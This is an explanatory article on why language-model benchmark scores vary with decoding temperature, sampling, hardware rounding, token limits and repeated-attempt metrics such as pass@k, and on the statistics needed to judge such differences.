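A tester can fix the prompt, ban written steps and tools, and still get a different score from the same model on the same questions. The difference can come from the decoding rule, which turns the network's probabilities into an answer, from random draws, and from rounding errors in the hardware. On a small test, each of these can move the score by several points.

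### One set of probabilities, several scores

The last layer of the network produces a raw number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Software divides each logit by the temperature before turning it into a probability. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, write the rule for token $v_k$ with logit $l_k$ and temperature $T$ as

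$$P(v_k) = \frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

At temperature 1, these are the network's own probabilities. A lower temperature moves probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software uses greedy decoding instead.

Suppose a test has two questions with one-token answers. On each question, the network assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three candidate answers. The first candidate is correct on question A, and the second is correct on question B.

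| Decoding rule | Question A right | Question B right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 50% |

At temperature 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Top-p drops unlikely tokens. A top-p of 0.7 keeps the first two candidates, whose combined probability is 0.75, and rescales their probabilities. A top-p of 0.95 would keep all three. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), samplers apply temperature, top-k and top-p in that order, and the recommended values for Qwen3's thinking mode are 0.6, 20 and 0.95.

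The network does the same computation in every row of the table, so the fall from 50% to 37.5% isn't evidence about its internal abilities. Greedy decoding doesn't always give the higher score. If the right answer were the second most probable on both questions, greedy decoding would score 0% and sampling at temperature 1 would score 35%. A tester who can read the probabilities can avoid choosing a decoding method by reporting the probability of the right answer.

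Temperature matters most when two or more answers have similar probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 0.99, the model will nearly always give it at any temperature from 0 to 1.

### Longer answers

When a model samples an answer of several tokens, it can make an error at each one. Suppose it is writing the product 18902532 one digit at a time, and each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong digit 0.1. Greedy decoding always produces the right answer. Sampling produces it 91% of the time at temperature 0.5 and only 43% at temperature 1. Baherwani and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their multiplication scores may be lower than they would have been with greedy decoding.

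In a chain of thought, a badly sampled token can also cause errors in later steps. A reasoning model may correct the mistake or build on it. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that the chance of reaching the right answer rises and falls along a chain, and that many tokens lower it.

Greedy decoding is risky for long chains, though, because a reasoning model is more likely to loop at low temperatures, writing nearly the same text over and over. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Temperature 0 may therefore suit a model's immediate answers but hurt its written reasoning, which would make the CoT gap look too small.

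A token limit can have a much larger effect. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) gave two small Qwen3.5 models the 2026 AIME with thinking on. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the models averaged 10.5% and 16.2%. The software cut off 84% to 90% of the attempts, so most of the wrong answers were unfinished attempts. With about 65,000 tokens, the models averaged 75.4% and 84.5%.

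### What experiments have found

Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from early 2024 or before. Between temperatures 0 and 1, they found no statistically significant change in any model's average accuracy. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text soon became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6. They tried five prompts on GPT-3.5, and temperature made no detectable difference with the one where they asked for only the answer either.

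On two of the ten question sets, accuracy on individual questions differed significantly between temperatures, although the average stayed about the same. The model usually got a given question right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which helps explain why temperature had so little effect overall. The analysis could also have missed small effects, because most of the tests had only 100 questions and the statistical test treated results at different temperatures as separate samples, even though the questions were the same.

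Small reasoning models scored less consistently. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks, including the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, changing one part of the set-up at a time.

| What they changed | Largest change in accuracy |
|---|---|
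| Random seed, the number that starts the random draws | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |

Higher temperatures tended to raise scores but make them less repeatable. The choice of evaluation software also affected the scores of some models. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on the AIME with each of two libraries, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other.

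Variation this large can easily be mistaken for improvement. The OpenRS developers reported that their models scored 10 to 15 points higher than R1-Distill-1.5B on three benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the comparison, with ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks, they found no significant improvement.

More recent results depend heavily on the size of the test. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B solved 66.7% of 60 mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at temperature 0.6, a difference of four problems. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) ran models five times at temperature 1 on about 300 questions per benchmark, and the standard deviation between runs was mostly 2 points or less.

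The models in these later studies wrote out their reasoning, which leaves much more room for chance than a one-token answer does. The studies' figures therefore probably overstate how much an immediate answer would vary.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding should produce identical text every time, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result rounds back down.

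The order in which a network adds numbers affects how the results are rounded. That order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together (the batch size). When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can decide which one comes first. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the two replies differed from that point on.

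Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of their AIME scores, in points, for BF16 and for the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

| Model | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.9 | 0 |
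| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 1.7 | 0 |

The reasoning models varied more because they wrote far more text and their two most likely next tokens were often nearly tied. Rounding is less likely to change an immediate answer, because it can do so only if the top candidates are nearly tied.

Users of a commercial model can't control the batch size, which changes with the load on the servers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies these changes as the main reason commercial APIs give varying answers even at temperature 0. Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version and 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's.

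Repeated runs are needed even at temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 Nano 30 times with each of several prompting methods. Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by ten points or more between runs at temperature 0.

### Different servers, and models with a fixed temperature

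Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on 4-digit multiplication on the researchers' own machines and 99.3% through OpenRouter, a gap too large for chance to explain. Both scores come from the same 1,000 problems, and random variation would typically move either by less than a point. More runs on the same server would not have revealed the problem. Since Baherwani and colleagues couldn't control how each provider ran its models, they advise against using their results to rank them.

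Many current models don't let testers choose the temperature at all. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, of which 33 offered no control over it in May 2026:

- 27 OpenAI models, from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, rejected the setting.
- Five Anthropic models, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, either rejected it or accepted it and ignored it.
- One Google model accepted it and ignored it.

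A model that ignores the temperature setting without returning an error is more likely to mislead a tester, who may request temperature 0 and report a random draw as a greedy result. On all 33 models, a single wrong answer could mean that the model always fails on that question or only sometimes, so the tester has to ask several times to find out.

### Trying other first tokens

The decoding rule can also determine whether a model writes out its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models a question followed by "A:", with no worked examples and no request for steps. Under greedy decoding, the models usually answered immediately. Wang and Zhou then started one reply with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each reply greedily.

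When asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, wrongly replied under greedy decoding that the year was odd. One of the alternative replies began with the year itself, "1964, an even year." The model could evidently recall the year and tell that it was even, but greedy decoding had led it to answer before writing the year down.

Wang and Zhou's method, CoT-decoding, also has to choose among the ten replies. It uses the model's confidence in the answer, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

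$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|\text{answer}|} \sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \left[\, p(x_t^1) - p(x_t^2) \,\right].$$

The gap was 0.117 for the greedy reply about Cage and 0.949 for the reply that began with 1964. For 88 of 100 school mathematics problems, the most confident of the ten replies contained a chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on the full set of school problems. The middle row uses majority voting, which takes the most common answer among ten sampled replies.

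| Decoding | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority voting | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| CoT-decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |

Ordinary sampling helped much less because the models gave much higher probability to first tokens that led to a direct answer. At temperature 0.7, single samples from Mistral-7B scored 7.5%, lower than with greedy decoding.

CoT-decoding, which Wang and Zhou present as a way to assess a model's intrinsic reasoning ability, measures what the model can do in writing without being asked to reason step by step. The extra 28 points for PaLM-2 Large therefore show how easily a no-CoT setting can fail to prevent written reasoning, and are not evidence of internal computation. The "A:" at the end of the prompt works much like a prefilled "Answer:", yet changing the first token was still enough to produce written steps. A tester who samples at temperature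 1 will occasionally get a reply like the one about 1964. Checking every reply would catch this, and allowing only the tokens "even" and "odd" would prevent it.

### What do repeated attempts show?

Sampling lets a tester give a model many attempts at each question. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, a tester draws $n$ replies, counts the $c$ correct ones, and estimates

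$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which is the chance that $k$ replies picked from the $n$ include a correct one. If 2 replies out of 10 are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

On questions A and B, pass@10 at temperature 1 averages 99%. Majority voting over many samples scores 50%, the same as greedy decoding, because the most common answer will be the most probable one. With a chain of thought, majority voting and greedy decoding can differ, since many chains may lead to the same answer. Whether 99% or 50% is closer to the model's latent capability depends on how reliably a model must succeed before we say it has the ability.

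Researchers have argued about this mainly for reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

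Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of the problems, at least one solution was properly reasoned.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any question the model has even a small chance of getting right. On one set of probability problems, the correct answers took only 30 different values, and an untrained model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. On harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the original model got 14.9% of the questions right at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. For the best trained model, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

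Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude lucky answers by counting an attempt only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues' conclusion depends on the judge, which Taşaltı and colleagues later tested on 720 correct solutions. When they changed a number in the middle of each solution and left the final answer alone, the judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 90% of the originals. It also accepted 71% of the solutions when they replaced the final answer with a wrong one. Wen and colleagues had checked the judge's reliability by hand, but these results considerably weaken their evidence.

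Other training methods may not have the limit that Yue and colleagues describe. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts after a teacher guided the model on problems that the original model could barely solve or could not solve.

Researchers still use pass@k to look for hidden ability, usually with some precautions. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses eight attempts to test whether a model can produce a correct line of reasoning at all. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 attempts, because a model given a very large number can find the answer by luck. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out purely multiple-choice tests, where guessing is too easy.

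All of these models reasoned in writing. Guessing is a bigger problem with immediate answers because there is no reasoning to check. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@10 of 94%. Long numbers are harder to guess, but guessing can still raise the score. Suppose a model can work out six of the eight digits of the product 18902532 and guesses the other two. It will be right about once in a hundred attempts, which gives a pass@100 of 63%. The successes would show that the model had narrowed the answer to a hundred candidates, but not that it could finish the multiplication. If having a capability means succeeding reliably, Cover@τ with a high threshold is a better measure of latent capability.

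### How large is the error from chance?

If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a 50% score is about 9 percentage points with 30 questions and 1.6 with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. A score of 50% on the AIME's 30 problems is therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32% to 68% on problems of that kind.

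Baherwani and colleagues describe their margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but most match a single standard error. For example, they give Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic score of 45.8% a margin of 1.6 points, but a 95% interval for 1,000 questions would be about 3.1 points either way. The 11-point gain from filler is still far too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences between models' scores with and without filler could be.

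Running the same test again removes only part of the error. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of getting question $i$ right. If the tester runs the test $K$ times and averages the results, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right],$$

where the bar means an average over questions. The first term comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and the second from random draws in the model's answers. If the model's answer to each of 30 questions is a coin flip, ten runs reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 2.9. But if it always gets the same 15 right, ten runs give the same score ten times, and the tester knows no more about how it would do on other questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. That gives a stable score on those questions, but only more questions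 can show how well it generalises.

### Comparing two settings on the same questions

A paired test, like the one Greenblatt used for filler, can remove much of the error in comparing two settings. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right without filler and 530 of a different 1,000 right with it. If filler had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

When a model answers the same questions under two conditions, only the questions where its results differ matter for the comparison. If filler turned 40 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries. If it turned 250 wrong answers right and 220 right answers wrong, the net gain would again be 30, but chance could easily explain it. This method is called McNemar's test, and Taşaltı and colleagues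 used it to compare a judge's verdicts on altered and unaltered versions of the same solutions.

Pairing works best when most answers stay the same from run to run. At temperature 1, many answers may change just because of random sampling, which can hide a small real effect. Averaging several runs for each question before comparing the settings reduces this problem.

### The cost of picking the best setting

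A tester looking for latent capability has good reason to try many prompts, fillers and temperatures, but luck will push the highest score upwards.

If ten settings are equally good and the model's answer to every question is a coin flip, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 14 points too high with 30 questions and about 2.4 points too high with 1,000. The bias is usually smaller in practice because some questions are easy or hard in every setting, which makes the ten scores rise and fall together. It is much larger if the tester counts a question as solved whenever any of the ten settings solved it. In this example, that would mean reporting pass@10, which is 99.9%.

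Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model before comparing models. To avoid inflating the score, a tester can choose the setting on a random half of the questions and report its score on the other half. If the chosen setting scores 56% on the first half and 52% on the second, the tester should report 52%. The tester should also try the same number of settings on each model, since a model that gets more attempts is more likely to get a setting that suits it.
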